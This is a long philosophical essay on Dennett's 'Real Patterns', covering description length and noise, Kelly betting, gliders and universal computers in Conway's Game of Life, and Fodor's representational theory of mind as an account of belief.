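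These examples suggest that the link to observers is too loose to help decide whether a pattern exists. The link helps explain which existing patterns people notice and use. Two recent writers draw a similar distinction. Gładziejewski grounds the reality of patterns in mathematical facts that do not depend on the observer, and uses the observer's aims and limitations to explain why people use one pattern rather than another. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, calls a pattern an objective feature of the data that "acquires significance only once an observer individuates it".

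On this reading, the criterion is more realist than Dennett's remark about observers suggests. A castaway whom nobody ever sees or interprets would still have beliefs, provided that a shorter description of her behaviour in terms of beliefs exists. That seems right, but it means that something other than a link to observers must make Dennett's realism mild.

### Three attitudes to noise

Dennett pointed out that people often don't need to recover every dot. Someone who needs an exact copy of frame A will describe it as bar code with exceptions at dots 7, 8, 11 and so on. Someone else may care how much noise there is but not where, and will describe it as bar code with 25 per cent noise. For her, frames A and C show the same pattern, although many of their dots differ. A third person may ignore the noise and say that frame A is simply bar code.

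Copy editors remove noise from a manuscript by correcting its spelling before it goes to the printer. Dennett illustrated this with a sentence full of wrong vowels, and remarked that in this one case he wanted errors to remain, though he didn't mind if the printer substituted different ones.

Descriptions become much shorter when they don't have to reproduce the noise exactly. In its review of *Brainchildren*, the collection in which Dennett reprinted the paper, the Bactra Review notes that random data in general are very easy to compress if one only wants to reproduce their statistics, because the way to model coin tossing is to toss a coin.

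But frame F now has a short description too. "Bar code with 50 per cent noise" is no longer than "bar code with 25 per cent noise", and both are true of the frames they describe. "Napoleon with 50 per cent noise" is also true of frame F. A short description that leaves out the details therefore can't by itself show that a pattern is real.

Ignoring the noise has the same problem. In a clean frame, 500 of the 900 dots are black, so a person who tolerated enough errors could describe the whole frame as black and be right more often than not. But making an exact copy from that description would mean correcting 400 errors, which would take about 892 bits. That saves only 8 bits, before counting the bits needed to state the rule. Describing the clean frame as a bar code would leave no errors to correct.

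The sensible way to combine the criterion with the looser attitudes is therefore to apply it to exact copies first. If bar code shortens an exact description of frame A, the pattern is really there, and people may then ignore the exceptions. Dennett didn't spell this out, but he introduced the criterion with exact copies and treated the inexact ones as serving "a somewhat different goal".

### Betting on the next dot

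People who leave out the noise can no longer reproduce the frame, but they can still use the pattern to predict. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses bar code, and the noise is as bad as in frame E, so he expects to be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has noticed a regularity in the dots that Jones dismisses as noise. Brown's rule is more complicated, but he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time.

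Dennett thought that both would get rich if they chose their odds sensibly. The mathematics was already 35 years old. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while he can still bet on the games at even odds. If the wire is never wrong, he should bet everything each time, and his money will double with every game. If the wire is wrong in one game out of ten, betting everything still gives the highest average winnings, but only because of a few enormously lucky outcomes. He would have a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty games, and he would certainly go broke if he went on forever.

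Kelly showed that a gambler who is wrong a proportion p of the time does best in the long run by staking a fraction 1 − 2p of his money on each bet. With p at 10 per cent, he stakes 80 per cent. A win multiplies his money by 1.8 and a loss by 0.2. Nine wins and one loss therefore multiply it about fortyfold, equivalent to a factor of about 1.445 per bet.

In general, his money grows at a rate of 1 − H(p) doublings per bet, where H(p) is the number of bits per dot needed to describe the noise. At 10 per cent error, the noise takes 0.47 bits per dot and the gambler gets 0.53 doublings per bet. At 50 per cent error, H(p) is 1, so his money doesn't grow and he should bet nothing. *A gambling interpretation of some quantum information-theoretic quantities* (2013) calls this the conservation theorem, because the growth rate and the entropy always add up to the same amount when the odds are fair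 and uniform.

Compression and successful betting measure the same thing. According to *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences*, a gambler who can compress a series of n bits to C bits can double his money at least n − C times. Over the whole of frame B, an efficient code for the exceptions saves 478 bits, so a gambler who knew the rule could expect to double his money about 478 times.

We can see why without knowing anything about the source of the dots. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) treats bets as code lengths, so an outcome with a description of L bits gets 1/2ᴸ of the gambler's money. As long as no description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to no more than he has. He bets each share on its own sequence of 900 dots, one dot at a time at even odds, and restakes all the winnings each time. He loses the shares on the wrong sequences, but the share on the right one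 doubles 900 times, so he ends up with 2⁹⁰⁰⁻ᴸ times what he started with. If the shortest description is no shorter than the bit map, he gains nothing.

This result covers only the 900 dots described. Dot 901 may not fit the pattern, since someone might switch off the program that prints the bars. A pattern that carries over to new data is called projectible, and McAllister treats projectibility as a second criterion in Dennett's paper, alongside economical description. Projectibility is certainly what matters for folk psychology, because people don't much care whether they can compress a record of what their friends did last year unless it helps them guess what those friends will do tomorrow.

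### Is Brown's pattern more real?

Brown claims that his own pattern is "more real" and that Jones has found a mere appearance. Jones answers that Brown has to work very hard for each prediction, while his own simpler method lets him place more bets and get just as rich, or maybe richer. He adds that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

By Kelly's formula, Jones can expect his money to grow by about 6 per cent per bet at even odds, and Brown by about 64 per cent. To keep up, Jones must make more than eight bets for every one Brown makes. That is quite possible if Jones can see the bars at a glance while Brown has to do long calculations. But if both can bet on every dot, Brown will soon be far richer.

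Brown also has an advantage in compression. At 5 per cent error, he needs about 258 bits to describe the remaining noise in a frame of 900 dots, compared with 823 for Jones. Brown's description is therefore shorter overall unless his rule takes at least 565 bits more to state. In that sense his pattern may well be better and capture more of what is there. Jones's pattern is still real, because describing the frames as bar code also takes fewer bits than the bit map, at least over a long enough series.

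The two patterns don't really compete, since Brown's is Jones's with something added. (Dennett later had the same two men bet on a person, using interpretations that conflict.)

Getting rich is also a less direct sign of a real pattern than Jones supposes, because it depends on who sets the odds. In *A resource theory of gambling*, the gambler's winnings depend on the ratio between the probability he gave to the actual outcome and the probability implied by the bookmaker's odds. If the bookmaker has noticed the bars too, he will pay less when a dot follows the rule and more when it doesn't. Jones will then make no money from bar code, although it is just as real, while Brown can still profit from the regularity the bookmaker has missed. So Jones's wealth is good evidence that his pattern is real, but losing his money would not have shown that it was an illusion. The bit map is a fairer standard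 of comparison than the bookmaker's odds, because it has no pattern built into it.

### Paying for accuracy

Dennett thought the choice between a simple pattern with a lot of noise and a complicated one with less noise comes up everywhere in nature. The best choice depends on how quickly one can detect the simple pattern, how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort one can spare for calculation. Usually nobody makes the choice deliberately. Evolution has built some of these trade-offs into our senses, and others are part of our culture. Dennett borrowed an example from the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird has to track insects one at a time, whereas an anteater averages over an area full of ants.

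Scientists make similar choices. Engineers mostly use Newton's mechanics, although Einstein's is more accurate, because the errors are tiny and the calculations are much easier. McAllister gives an example in which oceanographers use simple and complicated patterns in the same data, without having to decide which is the real one. The height of the sea follows an ellipsoid, about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. This pattern is very simple, but the sea's surface departs from it quite a lot. Irregularities in the Earth's gravity make the sea some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, winds and currents produce still smaller differences, such as the 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. Describing these differences as well takes more information but leaves less noise.

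Dennett's other examples are less comfortable for a realist. He said that a handy oversimplification may be attractive even if its error rate is high, and mentioned economists who treat people in a market as perfectly rational and perfectly informed. If this lets them predict prices better than chance, there is a real pattern in the prices, even though no trader is perfectly informed. A critic could likewise say that folk psychology picks out a real pattern in what people do by attributing to them beliefs that nobody has.

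If beliefs were hidden causes, as Fodor holds, this objection would be serious, and the criterion would not answer it. Dennett can reply that beliefs are abstracta, like centres of gravity, but counting bits does not establish that.

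## What does the Game of Life show about objects, players and beliefs?

A printed frame of dots is static, so Dennett needed an example between dots and people, in which patterns move and do things. He found it in the Game of Life, invented by the Cambridge mathematician John Horton Conway. Dennett thought every philosophy student should know the game well. A player sets up a pattern on a grid and applies one rule repeatedly, to see what becomes of the pattern rather than to win.

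### Three cells in a line

Each square cell of the grid is either on or off, and it has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. Time passes in ticks. What a cell does at the next tick depends only on how many of its neighbours are on now:

- If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell will be on, whatever it was before.
- Otherwise the cell will be off.

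Gardner (1970) introduced the game to the public in *The Game of Life, Part I*, using an equivalent version played with counters on a checkerboard. A counter with two or three neighbours survives. One with fewer dies of isolation, and one with more dies of overpopulation. An empty cell with exactly three neighbours gets a new counter. All changes happen at once.

Suppose three cells in a horizontal line are on and all the others are off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three, so they come on. Every other cell touches at most two, so it stays off. The line is now vertical, and one tick later it will be horizontal again. Conway called this pattern a blinker. Anyone who has worked through two ticks can predict that it will be horizontal after a million, because a million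 is even.

The rule has no exceptions and the grid has no hidden state, so in Dennett's terms there is no noise at the physical level. Someone who takes the physical stance, predicting from the cells and the rule alone, will never be wrong if she applies the rule correctly.

### An object whose parts stay where they are

The most famous pattern in Life is the glider, which has five cells on at any time. Here are its first four ticks, with # for a cell that is on:

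```
tick 0   tick 1   tick 2   tick 3   tick 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

At each tick, two cells turn off and two turn on. After four ticks, the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right. After eight ticks, none of the original five cells is on.

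No cell has moved, because a cell is a fixed place on the grid. Yet it is natural to say that the same glider has travelled south-east, changing shape on the way. Dennett called this a shift of ontology, a change in what one takes to exist. He began by asking whether the motion is real or only apparent, since flashing pixels on a screen are the psychologist's standard case of apparent motion. He then asked whether, if we say that only patterns of cell states move and not gliders, we should at least say that the patterns are real.

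*Emergence Explained* argues that gliders aren't real, because a glider doesn't turn cells on and a run of Life goes the same way whether or not anyone notices the gliders. Both points are true, but Dennett could accept the second, since on his criterion a pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it. The first is about whether patterns cause anything, which is a separate question. *Emergence, causation and storytelling* (2016), by contrast, considers a larger travelling shape called the Canada goose as real as the pixels that compose it, because it has a definite shape, speed and direction that anyone can measure.

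Physics gives some support to the second view. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2024) compares the glider to light, a travelling pattern in the electromagnetic field. Anyone who refuses to count gliders as real because they are only travelling patterns should also doubt that light is real.

A glider can't just be the sum of its cells, because it keeps leaving cells behind as it moves, so there is no one set of cells that it could be. Wallace makes a related point about a sealed box of water. The molecules are separate points scattered through empty space, while the fluid that physicists describe is smooth and continuous. He concludes that the fluid is a pattern in what the molecules do, rather than their sum or a convenient fiction.

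### What the glider saves

A glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks, so after 4,000 ticks it will be 1,000 cells further down and 1,000 further right, in its original shape.

A program that works only with cells has to do much more computation. At each tick it has to check the five cells that are on and the 17 others that touch them, since no other cell can change. Over 4,000 ticks that makes 88,000 updates, and each requires checking eight neighbours. A less efficient program that updated every cell in a square just large enough for the whole journey would make about four billion updates.

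Dennett's criterion counts bits, so it does not measure this saving in calculation. The five starting cells and Conway's rule give a very short, exact description of a film of the glider's journey, without mentioning gliders. Calling the shape a glider hardly shortens that description, but it reduces the calculation needed to predict where the shape will go. Dennett calls this "compression" too, although he is comparing two amounts of calculation. Someone who had watched the film without knowing Conway's rule would make both savings at once, because she would need far fewer bits to describe a shape that moves one cell every four ticks than to list every frame. Our position with other people is closer to hers, since we learned to predict their behaviour long before anyone knew about neurons.

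Programs can also take short cuts without representing gliders. *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life* (Rendell 2014) uses HashLife, an algorithm that stores the results for blocks of cells and reuses them whenever the same block recurs. HashLife is fast only where blocks recur often. Its speed is therefore evidence that there is order in the cells, but not that we have to describe that order in terms of gliders.

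Many patterns allow no such shortcut. The R pentomino also starts with five cells, and when Gardner first wrote about it, Conway had followed it for 460 ticks without finding out how it ends. Other enthusiasts later found that it settles down only after 1,103 ticks, by which time it has produced six gliders and 19 other small objects that either sit still or blink. Conway had chosen his rule to make the results unpredictable. People discovered that some shapes are nonetheless easy to predict, and deciding to talk about gliders could not have made that true.

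### Why "usually"?

The arithmetic for the glider works only if nothing gets in the glider's way. A stray glider from an R pentomino might hit it, and then it may never arrive. Dennett pointed out that generalisations about gliders therefore need a clause such as "usually" or "provided nothing encroaches". The cells still follow their rules when a glider is wrecked, so the collision is an exception only for someone who has chosen to predict gliders and ignore the rest of the grid.

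To drop the "usually", she would have to check every cell that could affect the glider. Nothing in Life spreads faster than one cell per tick, so anything that could interfere with the glider's shape at tick 4,000 must start within 4,000 cells of where the glider is due to end up. That is a square of about 64 million cells. If she found any others that were on, she would also have to work out what they were going to do, so it is usually more sensible to risk being wrong.

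### From gliders to chess

People who know how gliders behave can build things with them. Another small pattern, the eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks. A bridge of cells forms between them and then dies of overpopulation, removing part of each. The eater repairs itself, but the glider can't. The designer of a larger pattern can put an eater wherever she wants to stop a stream of gliders, without calculating what each cell does again. This is Dennett's design stance, and it carries the same risk as before, since debris can break an eater too.

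A pattern in the Game of Life can work as a computer. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads one symbol at a time from a tape, writes a symbol in its place and moves one step left or right, following a fixed table. A universal Turing machine can run any program. John von Neumann had designed a self-reproducing machine of this sort with about 200,000 cells, each of which could be in any of 29 states. Conway's cells have only two states, so the same job takes far more of them. Dennett quoted an estimate by the science writer William Poundstone that a self-reproducing pattern containing a universal computer would need about 10¹³ cells. With pixels a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across. Anyone far enough away to see the whole pattern would see a hazy glow.

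In 1991 this was a proof on paper. According to LifeWiki's *Universal computer*, Paul Rendell built a working Turing machine in Life in 2000 and a universal one in 2010, and by December 2024 another enthusiast had built a 32-bit computer. Rendell's *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* explains how gliders can store the symbols on the tape. When two gliders meet at right angles in a certain way, one of them turns back the way it came. Rendell trapped gliders between two streams of other gliders, where they bounced back and forth until a gap in one stream let them out. His machines don't reproduce themselves, so they can be much smaller than Poundstone's, and the universal one runs at a convenient speed on free software.

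Again, describing the pattern at a higher level makes prediction easier. Rendell's first machine had a table with only nine entries, one for each combination of three internal states and three symbols. Someone who knows the table and can read the tape can predict what the machine will write next without following the gliders. But she must know which arrangements of gliders stand for which symbols, and a stray glider can ruin the calculation.

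A universal machine can run a chess program, so Dennett imagined a huge pattern in Life playing chess against itself. Most people would see only flickering dots. Someone who guessed that it was a chess computer, and worked out which streams of gliders stood for which moves, could take the intentional stance and treat it as a player that wants to win. If the best move is rook takes queen, she predicts that the next stream of gliders will be the one that stands for that move. She may get this right without knowing anything about the program.

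Dennett estimates that the alternative would mean calculating the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. That is about a billion billion updates, which would take roughly thirty years at a billion a second. Studying the chess position might take her a minute, but she accepts the extra risk of the intentional stance, which is that the program may play badly. If it overlooks the queen, her prediction fails, even though every prediction about the cells and the tape can still be correct.

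Dennett called patterns like the chess game "intellectual" rather than visual. Squinting at the dots won't reveal them, but trying out interpretations might, as it does for a cryptographer with a new cipher text. A clever enough person could read a game of chess into any flickering dots after the event, by writing a long code book that matches whatever the dots did to the moves of some famous game. But such a book, like the list of names for the six frames, wouldn't shorten the description, and it wouldn't help predict the next move. An interpretation should therefore be fixed first and then tested by its predictions.

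### Ducking a brick

Dennett thought that the intentional stance saves as much calculation with people as it does with the chess player. If someone throws a brick at a woman, we expect her to duck, because she will believe that it is about to hit her and will not want it to. We could instead try to trace the photons from the brick to her eye, then the chemical signals from the optic nerve to the nerves that move her muscles, but Dennett thought that this calculation is, and always will be, intractable. The prediction from her beliefs and desires is also only usually right, since she may be looking the other way, or freeze.

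The brick is not an ideal example, because people flinch from fast-approaching objects by reflex. Somebody who knew about the reflex could make the same prediction from the design stance, without mentioning beliefs. Attributing beliefs is more clearly useful when the woman's behavior depends on what she knows. Suppose she is an actor, the brick is foam rubber, and the director has asked her to stand still. She will probably let it hit her. Nearly the same light reaches her eyes as from a real brick, so anyone predicting this by tracing photons would have to find the difference somewhere in the prior state of her brain, while we need only know what the director told her.

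With the chess player, though, we could in principle do both calculations and compare them, since anyone with enough computer time can run the cells and see whether the right stream of gliders comes out. Nobody has traced a person's behaviour this way, from the photons reaching her eyes to the movements of her muscles. It is reasonable to assume that a person's beliefs depend on her physical state as completely as the chess game depends on the cells, but the Game of Life doesn't confirm it.

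### Where Life is unlike nature

In 2026, MIT Press published *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, a volume of essays on Dennett's idea. One contributor is the philosopher of science James Ladyman. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, he says that real patterns are a good guide to what exists, but that the Game of Life is in some ways a misleading example of them.

The Game of Life has a privileged bottom level. It consists of a finite number of cells, each on or off, whose states determine everything else. As Ladyman points out, physicists have found no such level in nature. Their most basic theories, the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity, do not form a single theory, and physicists agree that the picture is incomplete.

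This affects Dennett's criterion, because "shorter than the bit map" is a definite standard only if there is one bit map. For a woman ducking a brick, we could list the movements of her limbs, the firings of her neurons or the positions of her atoms, and how much shorter a description of her beliefs and desires is depends on which list we choose. The choice hardly matters in her case, because predicting her from her beliefs and desires is much easier than working through any of the lists. Dennett also needs only some level below beliefs, not necessarily the lowest one.

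Ladyman also warns that the cells do not really interact. In Gardner's instructions for playing on a checkerboard, for example, the player puts a second black counter on each counter that is going to die and a white one wherever there will be a birth, then removes the dead counters and replaces the white ones with black. The player makes all these changes, and the counters do nothing to one another. In a computer, the electronics make the changes instead and produce the same gliders. The atoms in a brick, by contrast, hold it together by pulling on one another, and a living thing has to exploit physics and chemistry to stay alive.

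Dennett could reply that Conway's rule is the physics of the Life world. Switching off one cell can change what its neighbours do next, and that may be all the interaction his example needs. But Ladyman's point limits what we can learn from Life. The example may convince someone that a pattern can be a real thing, but it can't explain how a brain keeps such a pattern going.

Ladyman also notes that gliders appear in only one kind of data, the states of the cells, whereas scientists expect a real object to be detectable in several independent ways.

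He also says that patterns in science lose information in a way that those in Life do not, but this difference seems to apply only to part of the example. Three quantities give a good description of a gas with some 10²³ degrees of freedom, but nobody could recover the state of the molecules from them. If we know a glider's position and which of its four shapes it is in, we can fill in every cell. But the prediction that the chess computer "will take the queen" does not reveal the state of the cells inside it, and the prediction may turn out to be false. In this respect the chess player is more like a gas, or a person, than like a glider.

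### How far the example supports Dennett

The Game of Life provides the simpler cases Dennett promised, in which a view like his is plainly right. In Life, a person can consistently and correctly say that gliders exist, that there is nothing to them beyond the states of cells, and that what she says about their movements is only usually true. So mild realism can't be rejected on the grounds that a thing must either be one of the basic items in the world or not exist at all.

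Dennett did not claim to have settled whether beliefs are like gliders. He wrote at the end of his paper that he had shown that Fodor and Churchland had both gone well beyond their evidence, but not that either was wrong.

The chess player even fits Fodor's view in one respect, because it is a Turing machine that plays by reading and rewriting symbols on a tape. If people's brains worked in a similar way, Fodor could be right about what beliefs are, and everything Dennett said about predicting the chess player would still be true.

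## Fodor: must beliefs be structures in the brain?

The chess player in the Game of Life works by reading and rewriting symbols. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) thought that people do too, and that this best explains why folk psychology works. Dennett agreed with him that it works very well, but disagreed about why.

### Three conditions and a theory

In "The Persistence of the Attitudes", the opening chapter of *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor imagines a stranger phoning him in New York from Arizona to ask whether he would lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says he will be on the 3 p.m. flight. When he walks off the plane that Tuesday, the stranger is there to meet him. Asking Fodor was by far the best way to find out where his body would be, and mechanics would have been no use.

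Such predictions need the clause "other things being equal", because someone who says he will catch a flight may be lying or talking in his sleep. Some philosophers concluded that the generalisations of folk psychology are empty. Fodor replied that geologists use the same clause. A meandering river erodes its outside bank, unless it freezes or dries up, or somebody builds a concrete wall there. Geology has no terms for weather or builders, so nobody can list these exceptions in its vocabulary, but the generalisation is still informative. Dennett's "usually" for gliders is the same kind of clause.

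Fodor then asked what a scientific psychology would have to contain for folk psychology to come out right. He decided that it must recognise states that meet three conditions:

- They have contents that make them true or false or, in the case of desires, fulfilled or frustrated. Hamlet's belief that his uncle killed his father is true because his uncle did.
- They have causal powers. The same belief that is true or false also makes Hamlet treat his mother so badly.
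- The generalisations of folk psychology are largely true of them. For example, if a person wants P, believes that P won't happen unless Q does, and believes that she can bring about Q, then other things being equal she will try to bring about Q.

Fodor admitted that he did not know how much of folk psychology had to be true for there to be beliefs, but he wanted at least some of it to be true, and preferably lots. The second condition is controversial even as an account of common sense. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, argues against seeing our everyday understanding of one another as an early scientific theory about the mental causes of behaviour.

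None of Fodor's three conditions refers to a language of thought, or even a brain. Dennett's label "industrial-strength realism" covers both the conditions and the theory that Fodor thought satisfied them. If the theory were false, Fodor would lose his explanation of how beliefs are possible, but his conditions would not imply that nobody has beliefs.

Fodor's representational theory of mind makes two claims. The first is that an organism has an attitude towards a proposition P exactly when it stands in the right computational relation to a mental representation, an inner symbol that means P. Believing is one such relation and hoping is another. In Fodor's cruder version, to believe that it will rain is to have a symbol with that meaning in one's "belief box", and to hope that it will rain is to have the same symbol in one's "hope box". The boxes are shorthand for the different causal roles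 of beliefs and hopes.

The second claim is that thinking is a causal sequence of such symbols. When someone thinks "It's going to rain, so I'll go indoors", a symbol that means the first part causes a symbol that means the second.

### Why symbols?

Fodor's main argument starts from the similarity between trains of thought and arguments. At the end of "The Speckled Band", Sherlock Holmes explains how he came to suspect a snake. The danger could not have come through the door or the window, the bell-rope beside the ventilator was a dummy, and the doctor kept animals from India. Holmes is listing the causes of his suspicion, but he also expects Watson to find them convincing as evidence. If thoughts are physical events, it is surprising that one thought so often causes another that it also supports.

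Computers offer an explanation. A machine can search its memory for any string of the form "if X then Y", check whether X is also stored, and if so write down Y. Given "if it is raining then the match is off" and "it is raining", it writes "the match is off". The machine responds only to the shapes of the symbols, not to their meanings. Yet whenever the first two sentences are true, so is the third. Fodor called this "a perfectly terrific idea", and thought it the one major advance cognitive science had made on earlier theories of the mind. Philosophers who explained thinking by the association of ideas had never managed to account for rational thought that way.

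The argument shows how a physical thing could reason, but not that brains reason this way. To show that they do, Fodor argued that no other theory was available, so his case is weaker the more plausible the rival theories are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* traces this argument to his 1975 book.

Fodor gave two more arguments in the appendix to *Psychosemantics*. One is from productivity, the ability to think an enormous number of new thoughts with a brain of limited size. Symbols that combine would explain this ability. Ten names and five relations such as "loves" are enough for 500 thoughts like "John loves Mary" (including ones like "John loves John"), and joining any two of these with "and" gives another 250,000. If thoughts had no such structure, a mind would need a separate state for each one. In its full form, though, the argument assumes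 there is no limit to the thoughts a person could have, which nobody can observe.

The argument from systematicity does not need that assumption. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) restates the version that Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This isn't inevitable, since someone who had learned English from a phrase book might know only one of the sentences, but we should expect it if both thoughts are built from the same three parts. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* points out that the step from sentences to thoughts also depends on the premise that understanding a sentence means grasping the thought it expresses.

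One can accept that people think systematically and still doubt that their brains contain sentences. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) distinguishes the systematicity of thinking, which concerns what people are able to think, from the systematicity of what they think, which concerns the structure of the contents. Fodor took the first to be a contingent fact about human beings that needs a causal explanation. But perhaps we would never say that someone thinks John loves Mary if they couldn't understand the thought that Mary loves John. In that case, part of what looks like a discovery about people would come from our standards for attributing thoughts.

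That can't be the whole story, because something in the brain must enable people to meet those standards so reliably. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it incredibly unlikely that a system without structured symbols would manage it. (Whether neural networks do is part of the dispute with Churchland.)

### Sharp bars from a blur

Dennett used his dot frames to describe Fodor's view. The program that printed frames A to F first generated perfect bars and then switched some of the dots. On Fodor's view, as Dennett portrayed it, behaviour similarly comes from an orderly inner process, which the person's slips and observers' mistakes partly hide. On this view, someone with a "syntactoscope", an imaginary instrument for reading the shapes of the brain's symbols without regard to their meaning, would see the same pattern as a folk psychologist, but with less noise.

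Scientists often explain untidy data in this way. To show that it isn't the only possible explanation, Dennett printed three more frames. In the first, black dots cluster around five places across the frame and thin out gradually between them, so the bars have no edges. The computer then repeatedly placed a narrow vertical slit, three dots high, at random on the frame and changed all three dots inside it to the majority colour. The second and third frames show the results, and the third has bars with visible edges.

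Some arithmetic shows how this produces bars even though the computer never had a clean set to copy. Suppose that 70 per cent of the dots in a column are black. If the dots are independent, the majority in a group of three will be black with probability 3(0.7)² − 2(0.7)³, or about 78 per cent. Repeating the step raises this to 88 per cent, then 96. A column that starts at 30 per cent black drops to 22, then 12, then 4. Only columns near 50 per cent stay mixed for long, and the edges form there. On a real frame the figures would differ, because dots that have been grouped together are no longer independent.

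Dennett's point was that someone might know how the dots had been produced and still sensibly describe them as bar code. He did not claim that nobody could tell the two kinds of frame apart, and in fact voting is more likely to put an edge one dot out of place.

He thought that rational behaviour could likewise come from many small processes, none of which copies the reasoning we attribute to the person. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, although those principles aren't represented inside any bird. Brains shaped by evolution and learning might conform to principles of good reasoning in the same way. Dennett quoted the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who had said it would generally be absurd to read Aristotle's account of practical reasoning as a description of actual mental processes. She thought it described "an order which is there whenever actions are done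 with intentions".

Dennett thought beliefs seem so definite because people put them into words. A woman asked whether her friend is angry has to choose between "yes", "no" and a few phrases like "a bit", though the brain states that lead her to speak and act may be much more mixed. Other people then report her belief in the words she used, and it seems as definite as the sentence. Churchland had offered a similar explanation, describing an utterance as a one-dimensional projection of something with more dimensions.

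The new frames show that a tidy pattern need not have a tidy cause, but Dennett offered them only as a visual metaphor, not as evidence about the brain. They also leave much of Fodor's case unanswered. A process like voting might turn a vague inclination into a definite belief that John loves Mary, but it would not explain why anyone who can have that thought can also think that Mary loves John. The comparison with wings gives a reason why brains should have come to reason well, but Fodor was asking what mechanism would let them do it.

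### The queen that came out early

Dennett had raised an earlier objection, which Fodor quoted at length in *Psychosemantics*. The designer of a chess program had said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early."

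Suppose, for example, that a program scores positions partly by how many squares its pieces can reach. The queen can't move at all at the start of a game, but it can reach up to 27 squares from the middle of an open board. Such a program would tend to bring its queen out early without having any rule about queens.

Fodor accepted the example, although it contradicts his first claim as stated, because the program has an attitude with no matching symbol. He also ruled out two easy ways to avoid the problem. The attitude isn't merely potential, like a belief in a theorem that a person would accept if she saw the proof, because the program plays by it all the time. The more detailed rules that produce the tendency needn't be stored either, because another machine might have them built into its wiring. Every computer needs some built-in rules. If its principles were all merely written down, it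 would do nothing when switched on, like a blackboard with the principles on it.

Instead, he restricted the claim to the thoughts that rules operate on. Those thoughts must be explicit, he said, but the rules themselves may be implicit. He summed this up as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The chess program needs explicit symbols for the positions of the pieces because it calculates with them, but it doesn't need one for "get the queen out early", because that thought is never a step in its calculations.

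Fodor compared this with the discovery that water is H₂O. The discovery vindicates the everyday belief that there is water in the Charles River, even though the river is far from pure H₂O. Similarly, his theory required symbols only in its core cases, where a thought is an episode in a mental process.

Fodor also expected the brain to process many symbols that correspond to nothing a person believes, such as detailed instructions for moving the fingers when tying shoes. This didn't trouble him either. The category in physics closest to the everyday idea of a liquid includes glass, but nobody concludes from this that liquids don't exist.

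Fodor's reply is reasonable, and it makes his theory easier to test by specifying where the symbols have to be. But it concedes a good deal, since the designer's remark helped people predict the program's play and Fodor agreed that no symbol with that content lay behind it. We often describe one another in the same way. If a colleague arrives late to meetings and leaves early, we may say she thinks they are a waste of time, though the thought may never have crossed her mind. Mild realism handles these cases without adjustment, whereas for Fodor they are derivative. Dennett and Fodor therefore disagree mainly about thoughts that do cross someone's mind, such as Holmes's thoughts about the bell-rope.

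### Eighty-seven per cent

The other exchange was about whether anyone can identify a person's beliefs one at a time. Dennett had argued in *Intentional Systems* that we can predict what someone will do from her beliefs only if we assume that she is rational. Unless we assume that she also believes what follows from her beliefs, we can never rule out her doing something utterly stupid.

Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* (1993), replied that this was asking too much. Suppose people who believe both p and that if p then q go on to believe q only 87 per cent of the time. Knowing their beliefs would still give us some useful predictions. And if people really are that logical, then they are in fact fairly rational, and the interpreter doesn't have to assume it as an idealisation.

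They added that many predictions don't seem to depend on rationality. We can confidently predict that the Moon will look larger to a stranger when it is near the horizon, though psychologists aren't sure why it does. A chess player may reliably fall for the knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. A householder expects tomorrow's newspaper without looking into the newsboy's reasons for delivering it, because the newsboy reliably does what he means to do. Sailors on the Atlantic coast of the United States expect a south-west wind in fair summer weather, though few know what causes it.

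According to Fodor and Lepore, these predictions about people rest on intentional laws, which are stated in terms of what people believe, want, intend or perceive. If one such state reliably leads to another, anyone who knows the law can predict the second from the first, whether or not the step is rational.

Dennett asked how anyone could arrive at a figure like 87 per cent. He imagined giving a woman a 999-page true-or-false questionnaire with many logically related sentences. Suppose that in 13 per cent of the relevant cases she marks "p" and "if p then q" as true but "q" as false. The investigators would go back and ask her what she took the sentences to mean. If she stuck to her answers, they could hardly have better evidence that she had misunderstood the sentences. But then she may not have believed the first two, so they can't count her as believing both but not q. Dennett called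 this the Quinian circle, after the American philosopher W. V. Quine.

Dennett did not think looking inside her head would break the circle. Even if investigators found the same sentences written in her brain, they would need to know they were reading the belief box and not, for example, a box of memorised sentences. They would also have to translate the symbols into English. Dennett argued that they could do neither without assuming she was mostly rational.

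Dennett doubted that there were any intentional laws. Anyone who believes that five is greater than three also believes that three is less than five, but we wouldn't attribute one belief without the other. A law that could break the circle would have to be more like the discovery that everyone who wants to go to Paris thinks, for no reason at all, that candy is a better Valentine's present than flowers. He had never seen a plausible example.

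He attributed the Moon illusion to the design of the visual system, and the knight forks to the design of the player's search for moves. Such regularities can be highly reliable without being laws. For example, drivers generally need a key to start a car, but nobody calls this a law of automotive engineering. The explanation has to do with theft and the price of locks.

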